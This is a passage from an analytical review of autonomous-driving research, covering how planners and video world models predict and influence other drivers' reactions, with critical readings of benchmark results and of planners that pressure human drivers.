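The 46% may overstate the problem. A nudge around an obstacle is small and temporary, so the car may be back in the middle of its lane when the path ends. On a bend, the curve of the road determines which side the endpoint falls on. But the typical endpoints after "left" and "right" differed by only 0.01 m, so the announced direction gave almost no information about where the car would end up.

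It is also unclear how much effect a false reason should have. If the stated reason is that the road is clear but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text. A small effect is a problem for using the text as an explanation, but it could make the car safer.

When the researchers erased the object that a model had named, its new reason never mentioned that object, so the reasons do depend on the images. But the path didn't always change with the reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

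*CausalDriveBench* reports a more extreme result from a single scene, in which the car is accelerating through a green light. The researchers inserted false reasons, including one that the light had turned red and the car must brake at once. Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change, even when they also hid the camera images and the car's past motion. Without those inputs, a path that depended on the text at all should have changed, so the inserted text may not have reached the part of the model that computes the path. The test on 349 events is better evidence, and it found a limited effect.

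CEMA, a 2024 method for explaining a self-driving car's decisions, goes back a few seconds, simulates many ways the scene could have continued, and checks which of the other drivers' actions correlate with the car's choice. If the car changes lane in most runs where the driver ahead slows and in few where she doesn't, her slowing is a likely cause. The explanation therefore rests on comparing simulations rather than on anyone's account of the reason. As with Howard and Kunze's method, the simulations are only as realistic as the simulated drivers.

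### Obvious causes and mutual adjustment

When a car stops for a pedestrian in a crosswalk and drives on after she has crossed, almost everyone would agree on why it stopped. Labels are probably good evidence of the cause in such cases, because viewers know the traffic rules and have seen many similar stops.

People agree less about what might happen than about what is happening. For *CausalDriveBench*, two people separately labelled 50 moments. Their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.87 for whether something was actively affecting the ego but 0.63 for whether something was dormant. It was 0.75 for the type of link between two other road users. The Causal Agents labellers also disagreed about many road users.

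Labels can be wrong even when agreement between annotators is high. Two viewers who see a driver slow down just after the ego cuts in will probably both blame the cut-in. If the driver was slowing to take an exit, both are wrong, and the label overstates the ego's influence in the same way as a prediction learned from logged merges.

Mutual adjustment is even harder to label. Suppose the ego car drifts toward the lane line, the driver behind slows slightly, the ego car speeds up, and the driver behind slows more. Schmalfuss and colleagues' format can represent this exchange because each driver's action can have the other's as its cause. But the labeller has to divide a gradual movement into separate actions and decide whether the first slowdown, which may be barely visible on video, was a response at all.

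The labels also leave out most of the people who didn't react. A "because of" link explains something that happened, so if the driver behind holds her speed while the ego merges, there may be nothing to explain. She may not appear in the labels at all, since labellers include only road users who matter to the ego's driving or respond to it. The clips contain 283 lane changes by the ego, but an analyst can't tell from the links how many drivers could have made room but didn't. The links are therefore more useful for finding scenes in which somebody may have reacted to the ego than for estimating how likely a driver is to yield.

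## Planning a manoeuvre around other drivers' reactions

A self-driving car in a lane that is about to end has to choose a path, even if it is unsure whether another driver will yield. The simplest way is to forecast what everyone else will do, then look for a path that avoids them. This works well in light traffic, but in dense traffic there may be no such path, so the car stops and waits for a gap that may never come.

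### When every path looks unsafe

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the "freezing robot" problem in their study of robots in crowds. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless evasive moves. Uncertainty is an obvious possible cause, because a forecast of where somebody might be in three seconds covers an area of floor, and in a crowd these areas soon merge.

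But Trautman and Krause concluded that freezing has little to do with the individual forecasts or their uncertainty. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot that knew everyone's exact path could freeze if it had no model of how people and robots cooperate. People get through crowds because others step aside for them, and a forecast that ignores the robot's next move misses how people would step aside for it.

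Isele (2019), in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, studied the same problem in road traffic. His simulated cars are 4.8 m long, and in the densest traffic the average gap between them is 2.4 m. A planner that looks for a gap big enough to fit into may wait indefinitely, because such a gap opens only after the car starts to move over.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested a remedy by sending a robot 6 m across a university cafeteria at lunchtime. They completed 488 runs with several planners. The best one forecast the robot and the people together:

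p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) ∝ ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R) · p(f_1) · … · p(f_n)

Here f_R is the robot's path and f_1 to f_n are the paths of the people around it. The factor ψ is small if any two paths come too close at the same moment. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and takes the next step along its own path in that combination. Since ψ applies to the robot's path as well as the people's, the forecast allows for people making room for the robot.

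In crowds of about one person per square metre, this planner did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected the crowd. People also had to notice the robot, and diners hardly saw the original version, so the researchers made it bulkier and gave it a head and a sun hat.

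The formula gives near misses a low probability but doesn't determine who moves aside. The robot picks the most probable combination of paths, so it in effect chooses the people's paths along with its own, as if they had all agreed on a plan. That may be tolerable at walking pace, but a car merging at speed needs to predict what the driver behind will do if it pulls in.

### Treating a merge as a game

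Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave the influence a direction. Their planner works out how a human driver would respond to each thing the car might do, then picks the action that turns out best for the car:

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

Here x is the current situation, u_R is the robot car's actions and u_H is the human's. R_R and R_H are rewards, numbers that are higher for better outcomes for the car and the human, respectively. The problem is nested because the second line contains the answer to the first.

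Suppose the rewards for a merge are as follows:

| Ego car | Driver behind yields | Driver behind holds her speed |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | ego 1, driver −0.4 | ego −5, driver −5 |
| Waits | ego 0, driver −0.4 | ego 0, driver 0 |

If the ego car merges, the driver's best reply is to yield, because −0.4 is better than −5, and the ego car gets 1. If the ego car waits, she holds her speed and it gets 0, so the planner chooses to merge.

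Real drivers don't come with a table of rewards, so the researchers estimate R_H from how people drive. In her later account, Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, writes it as a weighted sum of hand-picked features, such as the distance to the lane boundaries and to other cars:

R_H = w · φ(x, u_R, u_H)

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights w that best explain how people drive in a simulator. In its maximum-entropy version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(R_H). If people consistently keep well clear of other cars, distance gets a large weight.

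This makes the human driver's response an equation in a structural causal model. The planner can put in any action, including a merge that nobody in the data attempted, and recompute the driver's response. The accuracy of that prediction depends on the weights and the list of features. If drivers care about something that isn't on the list, the estimated weights will be wrong, and the errors may not show until the car tries something new.

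Planning like this led the car to merge in front of a driver to slow her down, or to block two lanes so that she moved to a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get her to go first. The car took these actions because they had the highest reward under the model, not because anyone had programmed them as signals.

Sadigh and colleagues tested whether real people respond as predicted by having volunteers drive the human car in simulated traffic. The scenarios included making the volunteer slow down, change lane or cross an intersection first. The researchers compared the volunteers' paths when the self-driving car planned with and without a model of the human driver. The results are good evidence that a car can influence people, and they suggest that it can produce the effects it plans for. They are weak evidence of how often it would fail on a road, because nobody in a simulator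 can get hurt and a volunteer is probably paying more attention than a commuter.

### When the other driver doesn't play along

In the nested formula, the human driver responds to u_R, the car's planned actions, although she can see only how the car has moved so far. The model also assumes that she chooses her best reply.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the second assumption by treating the other driver as only "noisily" optimal. Applying the exponential rule to the table gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^4.6), or about 1%, that she holds her speed after a merge. Merging is then worth about 0.94, so the planner still merges.

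This sort of noise doesn't describe a driver looking at her phone, because she isn't choosing between responses. Suppose one driver in five hasn't noticed the car, and merging scores 1 if the driver has noticed and −5 if she hasn't. The expected value of merging is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the planner should wait. Sadigh gives an example in which the car senses that the driver is distracted and doesn't merge, but this helps only to the extent that the car can detect distraction.

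The formula also assumes that the ego chooses first and the human driver responds, an arrangement called a Stackelberg game. If both choose at the same time, the table has two stable outcomes, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone: the ego merges and she yields, or the ego waits and she holds her speed. If each expects the other to give way, they end up in the worst cell. Letting the ego choose first selects the outcome that suits the ego, but the rewards alone don't guarantee that she will accept it.

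Other planners have no leader. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) describes one from 2023, GameFormer. It forecasts a path for every road user, including the ego car, then revises each path using the others' previous forecasts, and repeats the revision over several levels.

Isele's planner instead keeps a running estimate of whether a merge in front of each driver would work. The estimate starts at 0.5 and changes with every observation:

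P_t = α · P_{t−1} + (1 − α) · o_t

where o_t is 1 if the driver appears to be yielding and 0 if not. With α = 0.7, two observations of yielding raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.755. The planner combines this with the size of the gap and the distance to it, and considers only moves that it can abandon if the driver doesn't yield. Some of his simulated drivers speed up to block the merge.

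Planning for a second attempt in case the first failed cut the average merge time from 15.2 to 14.4 seconds in the densest traffic, but made no difference when gaps averaged 9.6 m. Planning for a third attempt didn't help in any of the traffic conditions, which Isele attributes to too much uncertainty.

A driver who slows because of a queue ahead will look as though she is yielding. The car can check whether she is yielding by doing something and seeing whether she responds. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues let the planner choose actions partly for what they reveal about the driver's style or attention, such as inching forward at an intersection to see whether the car can go. They report that this works significantly better than watching passively.

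Edging forward to see how another driver responds is useful for the same reason as an experiment. In logged driving, people mostly merge when the other driver already looks willing to let them in. A car that edges forward to test the response isn't waiting for that sign, so the response is better evidence of the effect of the car's movement. It still isn't a randomized trial, since the other driver may happen to slow for a queue ahead at that moment.

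*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) shows that a passive planner can misjudge a driver who is stuck behind the ego car. The planner infers that she wants to go only as fast as the ego car does, because it never observes how she reacts to anything else.

### How a current planner compares reactions

Many recent planners generate candidate paths, forecast other drivers' reactions to each, score the results and choose the best. *INTERACT*, the 2026 planner by Distelzweig and colleagues, is a good example because it keeps these steps separate.

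The planner first uses the map to draw paths along the ego's route and into neighbouring lanes, joining them earlier or later. It combines each path with five target speeds, then keeps five candidates, called anchors, that differ as much as possible. In the merge, one anchor might pull in early and fast while another stays behind the driver in the next lane.

For each anchor, the SMART traffic model then forecasts how other road users would react. Each forecast takes a lot of computation, so the planner makes only one per anchor and assumes that drivers react to the manoeuvre as a whole, not to its exact shape.

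Next, the planner improves each anchor. It tries 24 variations of the steering and acceleration, keeps the best six, draws new variations around those, and does this ten times. It looks for the highest value of

J = S(path, forecast) − λ · (average distance from the anchor)

where S covers collisions, time to collision, progress, comfort and staying on the road. The last term keeps the path close to the anchor, because the forecast describes reactions to the anchor and not to whatever path the search finds. Finally, the planner picks the improved path with the highest S.

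When the researchers removed the distance penalty by setting λ to zero, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points in one set of hard scenarios and 6.7 in another. The search had found paths that used room the other drivers were making for a different manoeuvre. A very large penalty slowed the car without making it safer. The default λ is 0.1, but the planner drops the penalty if the anchor itself leads to a predicted collision, so the path can move furthest from the anchor in dangerous situations.

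Distelzweig and colleagues tested INTERACT in nuPlan, a simulator built from real driving logs, which scores planners from 0 to 100. On 30 lane-change scenarios, INTERACT scored 89.07 and the best competing planner that forecasts reactions scored 84.53. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that follows its lane and assumes other cars keep their speed, scored 61.55. On 1,118 mostly ordinary scenarios, INTERACT beat PDM-Closed by only about one point (93.18 to 92.12).

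The planners in these comparisons differ in several ways. To isolate the effect of the forecasts, the researchers changed only INTERACT's forecasts of other drivers. In the lane-change scenarios, the score fell from 89.07 to 84.71 with SMART forecasts that ignored the ego's path, and to 85.28 with forecasts in which everyone kept their speed. In a different set of hard scenarios, ignoring the ego's path barely changed the score, from 85.35 to 85.49.

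So accounting for reactions raised the average score by about four points where reactions mattered most. Nearly all of that gain came from better progress, since none of the three versions caused a collision in the lane-change scenarios. With only 30 scenarios, a drop from a perfect score to zero in one of them would lower the average by 3.3 points. The choice of candidate paths had a much larger effect, as removing the anchors lowered the average by 12 to 13 points in both sets.

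A planner can also do well without explicit forecasts. TerraZero, which learns by driving against copies of itself, beat INTERACT on the ordinary scenarios and on a set of 80 difficult ones. However, INTERACT did better on the full set of 335 that such tests usually draw from.

### Why better forecasts have helped so little

When introducing INTERACT, Distelzweig and colleagues remark that accurate forecasting models have so far brought only marginal benefit to interactive planning. They are referring to their 2025 experiment, in which they gave several planners perfect forecasts. Such forecasts are possible in simulation because a program can compute exactly how the simulated cars will respond to a given plan. A perfect forecast for those cars is therefore the correct interventional prediction.

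The table shows each planner's scores with its own forecasts, perfect forecasts and no forecasts. DIPP is a planner that forecasts everyone's paths and then adjusts the ego car's path to fit them.

| Planner | Ordinary: own | Ordinary: perfect | Ordinary: none | Difficult: own | Difficult: perfect | Difficult: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
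| DIPP | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 81.0 | 81.2 | 51.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |

Every planner performs worse without forecasts, so the planners are using them. But perfect forecasts help little in ordinary scenarios and worsen scores in difficult ones. In one scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian with the correct forecast but avoided her with its own inaccurate one.

This is odd, and the experiment doesn't fully explain it. DTPP learned to score paths using its own forecasts, so it may have learned to allow for their errors, in which case correct forecasts would make its scoring worse. Distelzweig and colleagues point to the candidate paths rather than the design of any one planner, since a perfect forecast can't help a car that never considers the right manoeuvre. In one scene that called for several lane changes, none of the learned planners they illustrate proposed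 any. When they added lane changes to PDM-Closed's candidates and raised the number from 15 to 60, its score in difficult scenarios rose from 41.9 to 63.7. Adding more candidates without lane changes barely helped.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) complicates this conclusion. In the study, researchers read driving networks' predictions from their internal activity and replaced the wrong ones with correct ones. The networks then often rerouted or changed speed sensibly, and their internal plans contained fewer collisions. In near-collisions, the networks had attended to the critical vehicle too late. Correct predictions can therefore improve a plan, at least when they are inserted inside the network in a form that the planning part already uses.

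The test itself is also limited. In nuPlan's reactive mode, pedestrians repeat their recorded movements and the other cars follow the intelligent driver model, which responds only to the space ahead. These cars brake for any car that gets in front of them, provided they can stop in time, and never speed up to close a gap as an annoyed driver might. The test would therefore hardly penalise a planner for overestimating how readily people yield, as models trained on logged merges tend to do. The four-point benefit of reaction-aware planning was measured among unusually predictable drivers, and it could be larger or smaller among people.

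### Learning about reactions during training only

*Causality-Aware End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Ego-Centric Joint Scene Modeling* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents CaAD, a system that plans from camera images. CaAD doesn't compare other drivers' reactions while it drives. It learns about them in training, which is meant to shape what the network attends to.

During training, an extra part of the network produces several versions of the next few seconds, each with a path for the ego car and paths for the cars around it. The training program finds the version whose ego path is closest to the recorded one, then adjusts the surrounding cars' predicted paths in that version towards the paths they really took. It does this only for cars that might cross the ego car's route and trains the forecasts for the rest separately.

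The program then uses reinforcement learning. It samples variations of the ego's path in each version, rewards those that are safe and make progress, and penalizes collisions. The neighbours' paths stay fixed while the ego's path varies, so a neighbour doesn't brake harder if the ego cuts in more sharply.

The original planner successfully completed 34 of 54 simulated routes in CARLA. Reinforcement learning without the joint forecasts raised this to 35, joint forecasts alone to 41, and both together to 43. On the full set of 220 routes, the complete method succeeded on 158 and the original planner on 147, a gain of about 5 percentage points, compared with 17 on the 54 routes. The complete method's success rate in merging was 60%, compared with the 50% published for the original planner.

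The ablation suggests that learning about the ego and its neighbours together improves driving, but it doesn't show that CaAD has learned what the ego causes. Matching versions to the recorded ego path teaches the network which movements occurred together, as in a conditional prediction, which can help even if some of the links aren't causal. Moon and colleagues also report a score of 91.1 on the NAVSIM benchmark, slightly above the previous best of 90.8. Other road users in NAVSIM repeat their recorded movements, so this score can't reflect any skill in influencing them.

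### Putting pressure on other drivers

A planner that can predict how people will react can choose an action because of the reaction it will produce, but whether planners should do this is disputed.

Sadigh and colleagues see influencing other drivers as an improvement on only staying out of their way, which makes a car defensive and hard to read. A car that edges towards the lane line, like a human driver, gives the driver behind a chance to see what it is about to do. Isele points out that a car waiting forever at a merge would also greatly frustrate the drivers behind it. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) goes further and proposes that self-driving cars could rearrange human traffic to fit more vehicles on the road. It notes that the car's optimization can "implicitly *manipulate*" what the human driver does.

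The table of rewards shows why this worries people. The driver behind yields because she would get −5 if she didn't, so the merge works by leaving her a choice between braking and a likely crash. Suppose she is driving a loaded lorry and braking lowers her reward by 2 instead of 0.4. Yielding is still her best reply and the ego car still gets 1, so a planner that counts only its own reward still merges.

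*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that game-theoretic planning was starting to make cars more aggressive, and proposes adding courtesy to the car's objective. Courtesy also helped explain how people drove in NGSIM, a public collection of recorded traffic. A simple form of courtesy would be to add the other driver's reward to the ego's own. In the example, merging in front of the car is then worth 0.6 and merging in front of the lorry is worth −1, so the ego would wait for the lorry to pass. Someone still has to decide, without consulting the other driver, how much that driver's braking should count against the passenger's time.

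Drifting towards the line is easier to defend than more forceful kinds of influence, because it leaves the other driver free to refuse. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* simulates a more forceful kind. If probing reveals that the driver behind wants to go faster than 23 m/s, the car slows down in front of her until she changes lane. This is partly meant to help her, since the car times it so that she can move into the widest gap. But the car would seem to her to be braking for no reason, and if the planner's estimate of her is wrong, the planner will have created the danger itself.

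A driver's expectation that a self-driving car will yield can cause problems whether it is wrong or right. When the car backs up at an intersection, the other driver will reasonably assume that it has seen her and will stay put. If it replans a second later and moves forward, she is already in its way. A car that pushes in but always gives up when she doesn't yield can pressure her only while she doesn't know that it will give up. Once drivers learn this, they will yield less often than predicted from the recordings. Making the car give up later would restore the pressure, but only by making the car more dangerous.

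People may also change how they treat each other. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023) studies situations in which two drivers have to work out who gives way and crash if neither does. As the title indicates, drivers can develop a habit of returning favours, but the habit can collapse when driving is partly automated. A planner that counts on courtesy might then encounter less of it than its training data contained.

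## World models in which traffic reacts to the car

A planner can forecast other drivers' reactions as positions on a map, but a policy that drives from camera images needs a simulator that also produces the images. Many developers now use video world models for this. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), Wang Liang, a chief architect at Baidu, explains that log replay isn't enough because the test is no longer valid if a software update makes the car change lane just a second earlier than it did in the recording. Testing on real roads avoids this but is slow. Baidu drives each new version of its model an average of more than 700,000 km with a safety operator before it carries passengers.

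### Generating a drive in chunks

A video world model compresses camera frames into a smaller set of numbers and generates them a few frames at a time, in chunks. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDrive*, a model from the University of Macau and the carmaker Xiaomi, describe the procedure. Let C₀ be the starting image, C_k the k-th chunk of video and A_k the ego's movement during that chunk. The probability of a whole drive is then

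P(C₁, …, C_K | C₀, A₁, …, A_K) = Π_k P(C_k | C₀, …, C_{k−1}, A₁, …, A_k)

Each chunk starts as random noise, which a network turns into video over several steps. To train the network, engineers mix a real chunk z with noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε

The network learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the real chunk to the noise. To generate a new chunk, it starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves the opposite way until t = 0. Different starting noise gives a different drive, even if the image and the ego's path stay the same.

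In a closed-loop test, the policy receives the latest chunk and chooses the ego's next movement, and the model then generates the next chunk. One chunk might show the ego crossing the lane line, and the next might show the driver behind slowing down. Because the network generates all the frames in a chunk together, the driver could wrongly start slowing a little before the ego moves. This early reaction can't start before the chunk does, but a network that receives the ego's whole path at once has no such limit.

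Each chunk depends on the earlier ones, so mistakes also carry over. Yan and colleagues therefore train the final network on video it has generated itself, so it learns to recover from its own errors. They also reduce the number of noise-removal steps from about 50 to four or fewer. This lets CausalDrive generate 12.4 frames per second on a single graphics processor, compared with about 0.3 for Vista, an older open model. Speed matters because reinforcement learning needs very many simulated drives.

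### Supplying the traffic or predicting it

In one design, engineers supply the future positions of all the vehicles, and the model generates what the cameras would record. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes direct control over the locations, orientations and sizes of other road users. This is useful for recreating a particular scene, but if the positions come from a recording, other road users can't react to the self-driving car. When it pulls in ahead of another driver, she keeps her recorded speed, and the model has to generate the resulting scene even if the two cars overlap.

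A separate traffic simulator can supply the positions instead. In the setup that *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes, the Alpamayo 1 policy chooses an action, a simulator called AlpaSim updates the road and the vehicles, and OmniDreams turns the result into camera images. If AlpaSim's traffic reacts to the car, the driver behind can now respond, but AlpaSim determines her response and OmniDreams only renders it.

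In the other design, used by Vista, the model receives the ego car's path and predicts how other road users will move. Such a model can represent their reactions to the car, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will, and its predictions may depend only slightly on the car's path.

Recorded driving makes this failure likely. A car's motion over the next second usually follows from its motion over the last one, so a network can predict most of the video without using the action. Another car's reaction also takes up very few pixels, so the training error barely rises if the network draws the road, buildings and sky correctly but leaves out that car's braking.

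The car in a model's video may not follow the path it was given. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same starting video and a new path for the car, such as a lane change or a stop. When the new path was a right turn, the viewpoint in Vista's video hardly turned. On scenes from nuPlan, Vista's average error in following the new paths was nearly seven times that of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3.

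A world model can follow the ego car's path perfectly and still simulate drivers who never react to that car, because following the path only requires moving the camera correctly through the scene. Developers therefore need to test other road users' reactions separately.

### What CausalDrive learns from

CausalDrive predicts traffic from three inputs: one image from the front camera, the ego car's path, and a text prompt about how people drive. The path controls how the viewpoint moves, while the prompt affects how road users behave throughout the scene. A "polite" prompt is meant to make yielding more likely, without specifying what any one driver does.

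Yan and colleagues first trained the model on 1,700 hours of front-camera video. They then used nuPlan recordings and SocioDrive-Bench, their own collection of 20,000 clips. About 80% of these clips come from nuPlan and the rest from CARLA, where they could produce collisions and other dangerous events that careful drivers mostly avoid.

They also added unsafe simulated manoeuvres, such as violent steering, so that the model would follow unusual ego paths. The idea comes from ReSim, an earlier world model that, according to Khanzada and colleagues, combines real expert driving with simulated non-expert driving. Simulation can also avoid the confounding in logged merges, because a program can make the ego car cut in regardless of who is behind, but the other drivers' reactions are programmed too.

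Yan and colleagues use rules about distance and timing to find interactions in the recordings. A candidate cut-in is one where the ego crosses a lane boundary with another car less than 15 m behind. It counts as an interaction if that car then brakes at more than 1.5 m/s², or if the time to collision drops suddenly within a set period. They label the clip as one in which the ego's cut-in forced the rear car to brake.

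Like human labellers, this rule can count braking as a reaction to the cut-in when the driver was actually braking for a queue ahead. The time-to-collision condition is even weaker, because a slower car that pulls in front of a faster one shortens the time to collision whether or not the driver behind reacts. As described, the rule could therefore record forced braking when that driver never braked.

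The rule also leaves out many drivers who didn't react, as human labels do. These cases remain in the original recordings, and the model trains on many of them without labels.

Language models then write the text that accompanies the clips. GPT-4o describes four-second pieces from the left, front and right cameras, and another language model combines the descriptions into an account of the whole scene, including its main interactions. A clip in which someone yields may therefore come with text that mentions the yielding. Training on this text teaches the network to follow prompts, but it also lets the network predict the reaction from the text instead of from the ego car's movement.

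### Forced cut-ins and polite drivers

Yan and colleagues tested reactivity by entering aggressive paths for the ego car, such as forced cut-ins, and measuring how often neighbouring vehicles slowed down as they should.

| Source of traffic | Neighbours yielded | False collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs | 0% | 100% |
| Vista | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| CausalDrive, prompted to be "polite" | 82% | 18% |

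We would expect the result for replayed logs, because the recorded cars can't respond. Vista's result suggests that predicting traffic from the ego car's path isn't enough to make that traffic yield much.

CausalDrive's 82% is harder to interpret because the prompt also influenced how the neighbours reacted. Yan and colleagues don't include a result for CausalDrive without a prompt in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over Vista came from a better response to the ego's path. They could test this by using the same prompt while the ego stays in its lane. If the neighbours still slowed down, the "polite" prompt would be making them drive more slowly regardless of what the ego does.

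The test also doesn't compare the 82% with how often real drivers yield to such cut-ins. The two percentages in each row add up to 100, so the test appears to count every failure to yield as a false collision. Some of those collisions could be realistic. If a car pulls in 5 m ahead of a driver who is looking at her phone, a crash is a reasonable prediction, and a simulator in which she always braked would make the cut-in look safer than it is.

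Engineers can still use prompts to check that a policy copes with different reactions. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the ego car edges into an intersection along the same path each time, but the other drivers give way under one prompt and rush through under another. To estimate how often the policy would crash on a real road, engineers would also need to know how common each kind of driver is, and they can't get that from the prompts.

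CausalDrive also generates only the front view. In the merge example, the driver behind disappears from the picture once the ego has pulled in ahead of her, just when her reaction matters. Yan and colleagues leave a surround-view version for later work.

### Training a policy in generated traffic

Yan and colleagues used CausalDrive to continue training DiffusionDrive, an existing policy. The policy chose a path, CausalDrive generated the video that followed, and another network turned the video into a reward:

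r = w₁ · r_collision + w₂ · r_lane

The two terms cover collisions and lane keeping, weighted by w₁ and w₂. Crashes in generated video are harmless, so the policy could learn from mistakes that no company would allow on a road.

This training raised DiffusionDrive's score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 88.1 to 90.7, slightly above the 90.3 scored by a newer version of the policy. As with CaAD, this score can't measure how well the policy handles other road users' reactions, because the traffic in NAVSIM's standard test doesn't react to the car.

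The individual scores are consistent with this. The score for progress along the route rose from 82.2 to 85.1, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 96.2 to 98.2. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions improved less, from 98.2 to 98.7, and the time-to-collision score stayed at 94.7. So most of the benefit seems to come from driving further and staying on the road. To find out whether reactive traffic helped at all, the researchers would have to train the same policy in generated traffic that ignores the ego car and compare the results.

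In another experiment, existing planners scored 0.779 in CausalDrive, compared with 0.690 and 0.728 in two other simulators. The researchers take this as a sign of fewer unrealistic collisions. They may be right, but planners would also score higher in a simulator whose drivers gave way too easily. A higher score is not evidence of a better simulator unless we know how the planner performs on real roads.

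### Predicting an overhead view as well

To make traffic react to the car, *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a model from NVIDIA and the South Korean university KAIST, generates two videos of the same drive, one from the front camera and one from overhead that looks like a simple animated map. It needs only one camera image to start, without text about how drivers should behave or the positions of other vehicles.

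The overhead video makes movement easier to learn. Each frame covers a square about 69 m across with the ego in the middle, so ten pixels always represent the same distance. In a camera image, a distant car that moves ten pixels may be going much faster than a nearby one that moves the same amount, and vehicles often hide one another. The overhead video shows vehicles as simple boxes, red at the front and blue at the back, and can include a car behind the ego, which would be outside the front camera's view.

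Two networks generate the videos, and each can use information from the other at every layer. The camera network can use the vehicle positions in the overhead view, and the overhead network can use details visible only in the camera view, such as the colour of a traffic light. Seo and colleagues trained the networks on about 670 hours of driving with annotated roads and vehicles, and used the annotations to make the overhead videos.

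To impose a path on the ego, the model takes the last overhead frame it generated and shifts and rotates it as if only the ego had moved. Suppose the ego was at position p_r with heading θ_r in that frame, and its path puts it at p_t with heading θ_t a moment later. A stationary object at position q relative to the ego would then appear at

q′ = R(θ_t)ᵀ [R(θ_r) q + p_r − p_t]

where R(θ) is a rotation by the angle θ. For example, if the ego moves 5 m forward and 3.5 m to the left without turning, a parked car that was 20 m ahead and 3.5 m to the left is now 15 m straight ahead.

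The shifted frames guide the overhead network, but its output can depart from them. During training, the network receives shifted frames as input, and its target is the real overhead video, in which other vehicles have also moved, so it has to learn how the traffic differs from a frozen scene. When it generates a drive, the process restarts for each chunk from the latest overhead frame, which reflects any braking or lane changes so far.

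This gave better control over the ego. On 200 clips from NVIDIA's public driving data, the generated path was on average 3.83 m from the requested one, compared with 5.88 m for a version of OmniDreams that received the ego's path without an overhead view. The error is still more than a lane's width, although part of it may come from estimating the path from the generated video.

Seo and colleagues then gave BirdDreams ego paths that differed from the recordings. In one example, the ego cuts in and the car behind slows down. In another, the ego continues through an intersection and a crossing car stops for it. With the same image and ego path but different random noise, some scenes end in a collision and others don't. A simulator should produce different outcomes when the outcome is uncertain, but it also has to produce collisions in the right proportion, which a few chosen examples can't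 establish.

### Asking people which video looks more realistic

No recording shows how traffic would have responded to the altered paths, so Seo and colleagues asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos. One video in each pair came from BirdDreams and the other from a version of OmniDreams that also had to predict the traffic. Both models received the same starting image, ego path and road map. Each person judged 15 pairs, for a total of 375 comparisons, and chose the video in which the surrounding vehicles behaved more realistically. The researchers told them that a crash could be realistic if the ego left nobody time to avoid it.

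People preferred BirdDreams in 57% of comparisons and OmniDreams in 24%, and rated the two videos about the same in the rest. After choosing, they marked what was wrong with the video they rejected. The table shows how often they marked each problem, as a share of all 375 comparisons.

| Problem | OmniDreams version | BirdDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion | 27% | 9% |
| Unnatural driving | 24% | 6% |
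| No appropriate reaction | 19% | 11% |

The smallest improvement was in reactions. BirdDreams was better mainly because its cars were less likely to slide, vanish or drive on the wrong side of the road. Raters also marked problems only in the video they rejected, which favours the model that won more often. They marked a missing reaction in almost half of the comparisons that BirdDreams lost (11 out of 24) and a third of those that OmniDreams lost (19 out of 57). The study shows a clear preference for BirdDreams, but it is much weaker evidence that its drivers react more reliably.

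The raters judged how realistic the videos looked, not whether real drivers would respond that way. If the ego car cuts in and the driver behind brakes smoothly, the video looks realistic, but it would probably look just as realistic if she held her speed and the ego car moved back. A model could generate smooth braking every time and still be rated highly, even if a third of real drivers wouldn't brake.

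ReactDrive did even better with raters, who preferred its reactions in 96% of 623 blind comparisons with five other models. It first predicts the position and speed of each surrounding road user, then uses these predictions to guide the video. When the researchers removed this prediction step, the share of frames with a possible collision during lane changes rose from 0.48% to 0.90%. A standard image-quality score improved very slightly, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the version with more possible collisions.

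ReactDrive predicts 4.8 seconds of traffic at once, using the ego's whole path for that period. A driver's predicted movement in the first second can therefore depend on what the ego does in the fourth, which is the error Tang and colleagues found in conditional predictions. ReactDrive also predicts only one set of movements for each ego path, so if four drivers in five would yield, it can't show both the common outcome and the dangerous one.

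Wang and colleagues measured how closely the generated vehicles matched real ones, but only when the ego car followed its recorded path. When its path was altered, they relied on the human raters for the same reason as Seo and colleagues.

### What Wayve and Waymo state about reactions

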